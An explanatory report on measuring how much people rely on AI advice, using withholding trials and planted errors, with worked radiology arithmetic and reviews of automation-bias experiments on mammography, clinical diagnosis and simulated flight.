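# Measuring reliance on AI by withholding it or planting errors in its advice

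## Why a team's results do not show what its human member can do alone

In many jobs, people now make and sign off on decisions with an AI system's suggestion in front of them. Evaluators usually count how often those decisions are right, which measures how the person and the AI perform together. To learn about the person separately, evaluators have to deliberately withhold the AI's advice on some cases or put mistakes into it.

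A radiologist is reading a screening mammogram, an X-ray that doctors use to look for breast cancer in women without symptoms. An AI has marked the scan as clear, and she agrees. She may have read the scan and decided it was clear before noticing the AI's answer. She may have started from the AI's answer and checked it against the image, ready to reject it. Or she might have glanced at the image and accepted the answer because the system is usually right. If the scan is clear, the hospital records the same correct result in all three cases. But how she reached that result matters when the AI misses a tumour, and by then it is late to find out.

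The *operator* is the person who makes or approves the decision while using an AI system, here the radiologist. *Advice* is whatever the system offers towards that decision, such as a label, a risk score or a drafted paragraph. Her *aided accuracy* is the share of cases she gets right with the advice, and her *unaided accuracy* is the share she gets right without it. A hospital that runs the AI on every scan can observe only her aided accuracy.

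*Reliance* is the change in a person's decisions that the AI's advice causes. A radiologist who would have called the scan clear anyway did not rely on the AI for that scan, even if the AI gave the same answer. Reliance in this sense is behaviour, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. People sometimes rely on a system they do not much trust because it saves them time. *Over-reliance* means following wrong advice on a case the person would have got right alone. *Under-reliance* means rejecting right advice on a case the person then gets wrong.

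Not all researchers include the words "would have got right alone" when they define over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found about ten that used a looser scheme, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had reached the same wrong answer before seeing the advice. Under this scheme, a radiologist who reads mammograms badly would appear to defer too much to AI, and her hospital might train her to be more sceptical of it when she needs practice at reading mammograms.

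A good score with AI help can also come mostly from the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave online participants hard questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had reported low confidence. Participants got 28.4% right without help and 38.3% right when they could see the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The model alone got 37.7% right. With help, participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model's suggestions were correct, but by only 5.3 points where they were wrong, a gain too small to tell from chance. People had mostly picked up right answers from the model, and there was little sign that they had become better at catching its wrong ones.

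### Automation bias

Psychologists who study cockpits and control rooms call the habit behind the third history *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates instead of checking other available information. In a *commission error*, the operator acts on wrong advice, as when the AI marks a harmless shadow as a tumour and the radiologist calls the woman back. In an *omission error*, the operator fails to act because no alert came, as when the AI leaves a real tumour unmarked and the radiologist passes over it. Omission errors are easier to overlook because the system gave no instruction to follow.

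*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted six times.

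Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for students without it. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, the aided students missed 2.44 on average and the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They led by about eleven correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and the twelve faulty ones cut that lead to five. A manager who saw only the overall scores would buy the aid, perhaps rightly, but would not see that the students using it were less vigilant. The figures don't show how often pilots or doctors make such errors, because the students did a simulated task with no lives at stake and the aid was a poor one, failing on twelve events in a hundred. They do show that a team can score better with an aid even when its human member becomes less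 vigilant.

In a follow-up with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, Skitka found that the pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference. Explaining the two kinds of error to them beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

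Similar lapses occur among professionals using current AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI.

### Two kinds of test

A *withholding trial* is a case that the operator must decide without the AI's usual advice. In the hospital, the software might hide the AI's marks on a few scans a week and record what the radiologist concludes. These trials measure how well the operator performs without the AI.

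In a *trap trial*, the tester plants wrong advice, or a target with a known answer, in a case to see whether the operator catches it. Suppose an accounts office uses software that marks invoices as safe to pay, and a supervisor slips in a duplicate invoice already marked safe. If the clerk pays it, the supervisor learns that the clerk can miss a wrong mark, which a year of correct payments would not have revealed. Airports run similar tests by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. Testers usually measure how well an operator catches mistakes by the *hit rate*, the share of planted errors or targets that the operator detects.

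An *injected error* is a mistake that testers plant in the AI's advice. A *natural error* is one the AI makes in ordinary use. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an example in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court cases that a language model had invented. Testers inject errors because natural ones may be rare, and because nobody may know the right answer when one occurs. However, an injected error may be easier or harder to spot than the errors the system really makes.

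A person can be skilled at a task and still fail to catch the machine's mistakes, so withholding the AI and planting errors in its advice cannot substitute for each other. Skitka's unaided students spotted nearly all of the six critical events, so the events were well within a student's ability, yet the aided students missed two or three of them. If tested only with withholding trials, the aided students might have looked fully competent. An overall reliance score cannot replace a trap trial either. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised the combined rate of following right advice and rejecting wrong advice by two to four points. But the explanations did not measurably change how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0% of the time without them and 37.7% with them.

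A withholding trial also differs from a test of people who have never used the AI, such as Skitka's unaided group. The radiologist who loses the AI's marks for one scan has worked with them for months. She may be out of practice at reading scans without them, or she may be extra careful because she notices they are missing. Both are examples of *carryover*, the effect of one trial, or of earlier use of the AI, on behaviour in later trials.

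### Who needs the answers

Hospitals need to know how accurate their staff are without AI because systems go down, and they need to know about the errors staff miss because patients suffer the consequences. Sánchez suggests that departments using AI regularly audit how their staff perform without it, but he treats this as a research question for now because nobody knows how often to sample or how large a decline such an audit could detect.

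Courts are beginning to face this problem too. According to an account that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which the use of AI may have played a part. A judge in such a case may want to know whether the doctor used her own judgement, and a log entry recording that she agreed with the software will not show whether she did. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding information she had if she rejects a correct one.

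Regulators can require human oversight more easily than they can verify it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Under a July 2026 amendment, this requirement applies from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for most medical devices that contain AI. Sánchez points out that a person can satisfy a "human in the loop" rule by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. Employers have the same problem. For example, a software company whose programmers accept AI-written code wants to know which of them would notice a security hole.

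The question also matters to the companies that build AI systems. Many plans for keeping advanced AI under control include a person who reviews its work, partly because an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it monitors. Xu and colleagues ran their experiment with that use in mind. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the issue will remain even as systems make fewer mistakes, because the remaining mistakes will be harder to detect among more convincing output, and because law and society will go on requiring human oversight. The first reason is a prediction, but even if it proves wrong, the second is enough to mean the question will still matter wherever a person must answer for the decision.

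### Why logs and questionnaires are not enough

Most of these institutions already have easier ways to get evidence. Their software records how often operators accept the advice, and they can ask operators how much they depend on it.

The acceptance log has the radiologist's problem across many cases. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, reliance cannot be inferred from the outcome when a person's first decision matches the advice, and with a good system and a competent operator, most cases are like that. Override rates are no easier to interpret. A rate near zero may reflect blind acceptance, but Sánchez lists other explanations, including an accurate model, easy cases and a workflow that leaves no room to disagree. A high rate may only mean that staff are tired of alerts. Researchers avoid part of this problem by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, then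 counting how many switch. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used this order. This is an improvement, but it changes the job, because a radiologist who normally sees the AI's marks straight away must now decide before seeing them.

Self-reports fail for a different reason, which is that people are poor judges of their own checking. Skitka's students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. They underrated the aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions, so a questionnaire about trust would have been misleading. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios and then describe their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Such questions still have some value. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people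 who reported relying more on an AI were more likely to follow its advice, but the same reports accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanations to decide.

### From radar screens to AI

The worry is much older than AI. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, traces it to British airborne radar observers in the Second World War, who missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and on his simulated display, the Clock Test, detection fell by about 10% within half an hour. Later experimenters found that people also miss more signals when signals are rare (the *prevalence effect*). According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), urging Mackworth's subjects to pay attention did not help, but a break or feedback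 on their performance did. Automation then gave many more people a similar job, as pilots and plant operators moved from controlling machines to supervising them. Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that operators must take over when the automatic system fails, although their skills for doing so deteriorate through disuse. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". In the same decade, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues measured automation bias in simulated cockpits. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency in experts as well as novices and reported that simple practice did not cure it. Experiments with AI advice multiplied from around 2020. Most borrowed a format from research on human advisers, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation and decides what to do with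 it. The participants were seldom professionals at work, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers.

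## What the two kinds of trial can identify

The radiologist could read a given scan with no advice, with right advice or with wrong advice. She would make a decision in each situation, even though only one of them will occur. Statisticians call these decisions *potential outcomes*. We use N for her result with no advice, R for right advice and W for wrong advice, and score each as 1 if her decision is correct and 0 if it is not. If N = 1 and W = 0, she would read the scan correctly alone but incorrectly with wrong advice, which is over-reliance.

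In ordinary use, the hospital observes R when the AI is right and W when it is wrong, but never N. A withholding trial shows N but not R or W. A trap trial shows W, usually on a scan where the hospital would otherwise have seen R. Nobody can observe more than one of the three for the same reading, because the radiologist cannot unsee the advice. Testers therefore randomly assign scans to each treatment and compare the groups' average results.

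*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation for judges' decisions, with one outcome without an algorithm's recommendation and one with it. For measuring reliance, it helps to split the aided outcome into one for right advice and one for wrong advice, because the two have opposite effects on the operator's decision.

The notation assumes that the result on one scan doesn't depend on the advice on earlier scans, which is false if there is carryover. It also treats "wrong advice" as a single thing, which is fair when there are only two possible answers. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, or subjective. A drafted report with one false sentence has no single W. The arithmetic below is for a task with two choices.

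### A worked example

In an invented example, a group of radiologists reads a test set of 1,000 scans and marks each one as clear or suspicious. The AI is right on 90% of the scans. Without its advice, the radiologists are right on 80% of the scans, whether the AI would have been right or wrong. With its advice, they are right on 95% of the scans where the AI is right and 50% of those where it is wrong.

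| Scans | Number | Right without advice | Right with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 900 | 720 (80%) | 855 (95%) | +15 points |
| AI is wrong | 100 | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) | −30 points |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 905 (90.5%) | +10.5 points |

If the hospital withholds the advice on randomly chosen scans and compares overall accuracy, it will find that the AI adds 10.5 points. This is a good reason to keep the system. But the figure averages a 15-point gain on the scans the AI gets right and a 30-point loss on those it gets wrong (0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 30 = 10.5). The loss is hard to see in the average because the AI is wrong on only a tenth of the scans.

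The hospital could look for the loss in its withholding data if the software had recorded the advice it hid and somebody later confirmed the correct reading of each scan. But the AI would be wrong in only about five of 50 withholding trials. A trap trial measures the 50% faster because the tester decides when the advice is wrong. The 50% still has to be compared with the 80% that radiologists score on these scans without advice, since radiologists who could read only half of them correctly on their own would also score 50%. The eye-tracking study of British breast-screening readers measured accuracy both with and without the AI's advice, using real cancers that the AI had missed.

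The rate at which radiologists agree with the AI is a poor measure of how much they depend on it. In a two-choice task, a radiologist and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong. The aided radiologists therefore agree with the AI on 855 + 50 = 905 scans, or 90.5%. (This equals their accuracy only because they were right on exactly half of the AI's errors.) Without seeing the advice, they would still have matched it on 720 + 20 = 740 scans, or 74%, so the advice caused 16.5 points of the agreement. Treating the whole 90.5% as dependence would overstate it by more than five times.

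The same thing happens in real decisions. In a Wisconsin bail experiment (described in a later section), Ben-Michael and colleagues found that decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had.

### How often wrong advice spoils a right answer

The loss of 30 points is a net figure. Wrong advice may have spoiled more than 30 right answers if it also turned some wrong answers into right ones. To see how many it spoiled, we can sort the 100 scans on which the AI is wrong by whether the answer to each would be right without the advice and whether it would be right with it.

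| | Right with wrong advice | Wrong with wrong advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | a | b | 80 |
| Wrong alone | c | d | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The trials supply the totals but not the four cells. Over-reliance is b, the number of scans that wrong advice turned from right to wrong. The first row gives a + b = 80 and the first column gives a + c = 50, so b − c = 30 and b is at least 30. It is at most 50, because the radiologists got only 50 scans wrong with the advice. Over-reliance is therefore between 30% and 50% of cases. Running more trials will make the 80 and the 50 more precise but will not narrow this range, because each reading happens either with the advice or without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid such quantities in their analysis because these depend on two outcomes for the same case and need extra assumptions.

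Setting b at 30 assumes that c = 0, meaning that wrong advice never turns a wrong answer into a right one. This can fail even in a two-choice task, where it seems almost certain. A radiologist who would have mistakenly called a scan clear might see the AI call it clear too, but mark it as suspicious because the AI's explanation pointed at an irrelevant part of the image and made her look again. She might also change her answer regardless of the advice, since people do not always give the same answer when they read the same scan twice. If her results with and without the advice were completely unrelated, b would be 80% of 50, or 40, and c would be 10. It is therefore safer to treat 30% as a minimum for b.

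The looser scheme from the previous section counts every acceptance of wrong advice, so it would put the figure at 50%, the top of the range. Under-reliance can be calculated without bounds because it includes every scan the radiologists get wrong despite right advice, which is 45 of the 900.

### Asking for an answer first

Researchers can avoid the bounds by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, because that first answer stands in for N on the same case where the researchers later observe R or W.

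Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on this design, and ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use at least one of them. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues drop the four in which the first answer already matches the advice, since those cannot reveal reliance. They sort the rest into two ratios:

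- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases on which people switched to the right answer, out of all those where they started wrong and received right advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases on which people kept the right answer, out of all those where they started right and received wrong advice.

A perfect score on both measures is 1, or 100%. Suppose the radiologists had answered before seeing the AI's advice, that their final answers matched the worked example, and that right advice never made a right answer wrong and wrong advice never made a wrong answer right. They would have started wrong on 180 scans where the AI was right and corrected their answers on 135, for a relative AI reliance of 75%. They would have started right on 80 scans where the AI was wrong and kept their answers on 50, for a relative self-reliance of 62.5%.

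Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 online participants, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. The researchers concluded that people were good at recognising wrong advice but made too little use of right advice. However, a relative self-reliance of 71.9% means that people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time, about as often as they abandoned a wrong answer for right advice (29.6%). It looks more as if they mostly stuck with their first answer, whatever the advice. This would not be surprising, because people were right only about 55% of the time on their own and had little basis for judging the AI's verdicts. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, while relative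 self-reliance was similar at 69.5%. People in that group may therefore have been somewhat able to tell right advice from wrong, but this shows only when the two ratios are compared.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, apply the answer-first approach to doctors. They reanalysed four studies in which 330 clinicians made about 15,000 diagnostic decisions from knee scans, heart traces, spinal X-rays or endoscopy videos. The clinicians changed their answers after seeing the AI's advice in only 8% of cases overall, ranging from 6% for the knee scans to 24% for the spinal X-rays. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 71% to 81% of the time, which on its own would suggest a good deal of dependence, but most of that agreement was there before the AI gave its advice.

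Campagner and colleagues propose an Influence Index, which is agreement with the AI after the advice minus agreement before it, with both figures corrected for chance agreement. The index was 0.27 for seven orthopaedists reading the X-rays and about zero for twelve radiologists reading the knee scans. Like the 16.5 points in the worked example, it measures how far people moved towards the AI, not whether they were right to move.

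They also object that Schemmer and colleagues' ratios rest on few cases, since most decisions fall outside the denominators. For automation bias they prefer an odds ratio that compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it, each counted against all other decisions. A value near or below 1 is supposed to indicate no significant automation bias. This seems too lenient. The radiologists in the worked example gave up 30 right answers and kept 50, so their odds ratio is (30/970) ÷ (50/950), or 0.59, although wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 points. Including the other 920 decisions also adds little information, because the result still depends almost entirely on the 30 and the 50. Relative self-reliance is easier to interpret, and a researcher can report how few cases it rests on.

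When the decision is a number, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moved from their first estimate as a fraction of the distance to the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the average for pathologists was 0.51, so they typically moved about halfway. This measure, too, does not distinguish between moving towards the truth and moving away from it.

### Whether committing to an answer changes the next one

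The problem with all of these measures is that a person who has already given an answer may treat advice differently from one who has not. If so, the final answer in an answer-first study is neither R nor W as they would occur in normal work.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw the AI's results with the X-rays. The other group recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the AI's results and could revise. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses when it disagreed. They also found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

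This is a small study with different people in each group, and the researchers chose images on which experts disagreed, where advice can have more effect. For critical or life-threatening findings, the order made very little difference. Earlier experiments with lay people, which Fogliato and colleagues review, had mixed results. One found slightly better predictions when people answered first, another found less reliance on wrong advice, and a third found no difference. But there are good psychological reasons to expect an effect. Reopening a finished judgement takes effort, people look for evidence that supports what they have already said, and they regret a reversal more even when it improves the result.

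If the veterinary result holds more widely, answer-first studies will overstate relative self-reliance and understate relative AI reliance, making operators look more resistant to advice than they are in a workflow that shows the advice immediately. The first answer may also understate what operators can do alone, since they might not try as hard when they know help is coming. Withholding and trap trials on separate cases avoid both problems but yield only the 30-to-50% range. A tester with enough cases could use both methods and check whether final accuracy differs between them. If it does not, the answer-first figures are more believable.

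### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Even with both answers, researchers can misread why a team does badly. The operator may follow the AI too often or too seldom, or she may follow it about as often as she should but on the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, doesn't distinguish these two failures.

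They define the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the operator sides with the AI. The worked example again assumes that right advice never hurts and wrong advice never helps. The radiologists' own answers differ from the AI's on 260 scans, of which the AI is right on 180 and the radiologists on 80. The radiologists side with the AI on 135 of the 180 and 30 of the 80, or 165 in all, so their reliance level is 63%.

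Guo and colleagues then compare the operator with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses one. The example has four scores to compare.

| Who decides | Scans right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Someone who always follows the better single source, here the AI | 900 |
| The radiologists | 905 |
| A perfect chooser who must side with the AI on exactly 165 disagreements | 965 |
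| A perfect chooser with no such limit | 980 |

A perfect chooser gets 980 scans right because both the radiologists and the AI are wrong on the remaining 20. Combining the two sources can therefore gain at most 980 − 900 = 80 scans. *Reliance loss* is the share of this possible gain that the radiologists lose by siding with the AI too often or too seldom, which is (980 − 965)/80, or 19%. *Discrimination loss* is the share they lose by siding with it on the wrong scans, which is (965 − 905)/80, or 75%. They achieve the remaining 6% of the possible gain.

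Someone who always chose correctly would side with the AI on 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69%, so by this measure the radiologists rely on it slightly too little. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was wrong would see the radiologists accept its advice half the time, and might tell them to be more sceptical. They would then reject more correct advice too, unless they also got better at telling correct advice from wrong.

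The radiologists could reach 980 only if something in each scan showed whose answer was right. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person might learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If all of the AI's errors were random and nobody could detect them, the best policy would be to always follow either the radiologist or the AI, whichever is more accurate, and 900 would be the most they could reach. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit for the rational score. For the upper limit, they assume the right choice can be known in every case, as in the table. For the lower limit, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group and check it on data they had set aside. A large discrimination loss therefore does not prove that operators were careless, because some of it may be unavoidable.

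*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by its strategy. A radiologist who follows an AI that is usually more accurate than she is, when nothing in the scan suggests a problem, has a sound strategy even if the AI has missed a tumour. Strategy is the fairer standard for judging her, but a hospital that wants to know how many of the AI's mistakes its staff would stop needs to measure outcomes.

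Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, and their conclusions changed once they separated how often people followed the AI from how well they chose when to follow it. In the first, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions did. In the second, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their opinions, which made the experiment a poor test of teamwork. In the third, on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, asking people to answer before seeing the AI's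 advice brought their reliance level closer to the ideal but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

This framework requires the operator's own answer and her final answer on the same case, so the same objection about commitment applies. It also assumes that she forms her own view and looks at the AI's before deciding. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the measure gives wrong results if she ignores the advice or accepts it without thinking. A hospital most wants to find the radiologist who glances at the image and clicks "agree", but a study that asks for her own answer first makes her do the reading she would have skipped.

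### Why planted errors can mislead

The worked example assumes that radiologists' unaided accuracy is 80% whether the AI's own advice would be right or wrong. Under that assumption, a trap trial on any scan would show how radiologists handle the AI's real mistakes. In practice, scans with planted errors and scans with real ones are likely to differ in difficulty. Blurred images and tumours hidden in dense tissue are hard for both people and software, so the AI's real errors tend to occur on scans that people also find hard, whereas errors planted at random will fall on scans of average difficulty.

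Suppose the radiologists working alone still get 80% of all scans right, but only 50% of the 100 scans on which the AI is wrong. Suppose also that the AI's wrong advice lowers their accuracy on those 100 scans to 30%, while injected errors on randomly chosen scans lower it from 80% to 50%, as before.

| | Right alone | Right with wrong advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected errors on random scans | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
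| The AI's natural errors | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

The trap trials would give a hit rate of 50%, but the radiologists really catch only 30% of the AI's mistakes, so the hospital would be too confident in their ability to catch them. It would also overestimate the harm done by the advice, at 30 points instead of 20, because the radiologists would have been wrong on many of the hard scans even without it. The hospital could make a larger error by mixing the rows and subtracting the 30% from the overall unaided accuracy of 80%, which gives a loss of 50 points, more than twice the true figure.

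Planting errors can also lead a tester to underestimate how many real ones the staff would catch. This would happen if the tester planted only plausible errors, because some real AI mistakes are obvious to people, such as mistaking a marker on the film for a growth. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) illustrates the risk of guessing the direction of the bias. Its more able participants scored higher on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance when the cases were complex than when they were simple, though one might have expected them to do worse. The differences were uncertain, with ranges of roughly 1 to 16 points and 0 to 12 points.

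Many experiments leave this problem unsolved. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers often ignore task difficulty when they measure reliance, and that seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes the researchers place themselves. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), a study of how people become anchored to an AI's predictions, deliberately placed errors where people were expected to do better without the AI than with it. This makes sense for showing that anchoring exists, but the resulting hit rate cannot be used as a forecast for any real system.

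A tester can get closer to natural errors by reusing mistakes the AI has already made. Schemmer and colleagues did this with a hotel-review classifier that was right on 86% of reviews. They selected cases so that half of the advice participants saw was wrong. The mistakes were the classifier's own, but participants met them far more often than they would have in normal use. A hospital could do something similar with less distortion by keeping a file of scans its AI had misread. It could slip a few into the ordinary workload with the original wrong advice attached, and give the same scans to other radiologists with no advice. The hospital could then estimate W and N on cases the AI had really misread. The file would still be incomplete, because it could contain only the mistakes that somebody had noticed.

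## Experiments that plant wrong advice

Researchers who have no record of real AI mistakes can make up the wrong advice themselves. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In their study, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and gave every one a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category. Sánchez explains that the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had only simulated it.

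The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The group sizes and average experience come from a trade-press report, Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Drop |
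|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. They were also the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, a mistake that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

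### Help and harm in the same number

It is tempting to read the 59.9 points as the damage that wrong advice did to the beginners. But Dratsch and colleagues had nobody read the mammograms without AI, a limitation they acknowledge. In the notation of the previous section, they measured R and W but not N, and the drop from R to W adds two effects together:

R − W = (R − N) + (N − W)

Here R − N is the accuracy a radiologist gains from right advice, compared with working unaided, and N − W is the accuracy lost to wrong advice, which is the only part of the drop that is harm. The table below splits the drop into these two parts for two of the groups, using invented figures for their unaided accuracy.

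| Radiologists | Correct alone (invented) | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 45% | 34.7 points | 25.2 points | 59.9 points |
| Very experienced | 75% | 7.3 points | 29.5 points | 36.8 points |

With these figures, wrong advice does more damage to the veterans than to the beginners, even though the veterans' drop is much smaller. The answer would be different if the beginners could get 70% right alone, because wrong advice would then have lowered their score by about 50 points. In the real results, when the advice was right, radiologists with five months' experience scored almost the same as those with eleven years. Unless experience is worthless for reading mammograms, right advice must have helped the beginners more, so part of their larger drop is the loss of that help.

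The comparison also relies on the mammograms with wrong suggestions being no harder than the rest. Even so, drops of 37 to 60 points are large enough to be good evidence that suggestions change the decisions of radiologists, including very experienced ones.

The experiment is a poor guide to how often radiologists follow wrong advice in a clinic. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the readings. These two problems may bias the result in opposite directions. Radiologists who notice that the AI is often wrong should become more careful, which would make the experiment understate the danger. But they may also take less care because they know no patient is waiting for the result, and the experiment would then overstate the danger.

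The British eye-tracking study did include unaided readings, so the full 32-point loss on cancers the AI had missed was harm from its advice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked less often and for less time at cancers the AI left unmarked. The advice seems to have changed where they looked as well as what they concluded. But the study has some of the same weaknesses, because it had ten readers and a test set full of AI errors.

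### Doctors and a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that is also limited by the lack of an unaided group. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got the recommendations as the model had written them. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

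Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

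Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than one between easy and hard mammograms. But because the control group also had the model's help, the 14 points again combine the loss of good advice with the harm of bad advice. They are also an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the altered cases was about 28 points. But they may not have, because a doctor who spots one bad recommendation may start to doubt the good ones. The average also includes any physician who never looked at the recommendations, so it measures the effect of offering wrong advice, which is smaller than the effect of reading it.

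In another trial, described by Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases and scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. If ChatGPT-4o's good advice helped the physicians in Pakistan as little, most of their 14-point gap was harm from the wrong advice. This is only a guess, because the doctors and cases were different.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect these physicians. As Sánchez notes, it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped; untrained physicians might have done even worse.

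### Experiments with an unaided group

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a task simple enough to show whether advice helped or harmed. In their first experiment, 169 psychology students judged whether tissue samples showed signs of an invented disease. Each sample was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and the students had to decide which colour was more common. For 85 of them, a label supposedly from an AI appeared above each sample, reading "positive" or "negative". The other 84 saw only the samples.

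The labels were right on 50 of the 60 samples. They were wrong on all ten samples that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. None of these appeared among the first ten samples, so the students had time to start trusting the labels.

On the ten samples with wrong labels, the students with the AI made 2.21 mistakes on average and the unaided students made 0.69, so wrong advice lowered accuracy from 93% to 78%. On the mirror-image samples, with 60% dark cells and correct labels, the error rate was 1% for the aided students and 3% for the unaided ones. Right advice could help only a little because the task was so easy. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice therefore came almost entirely from the harm done by wrong advice, which may be far from true for beginners reading mammograms.

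The number of mistakes varied widely between students in the aided group. The standard deviation was 3.17 mistakes, larger than the mean, which suggests that many students made few mistakes and some followed the wrong labels almost every time. A supervisor who looked only at the average for her staff would not know which of them needed help.

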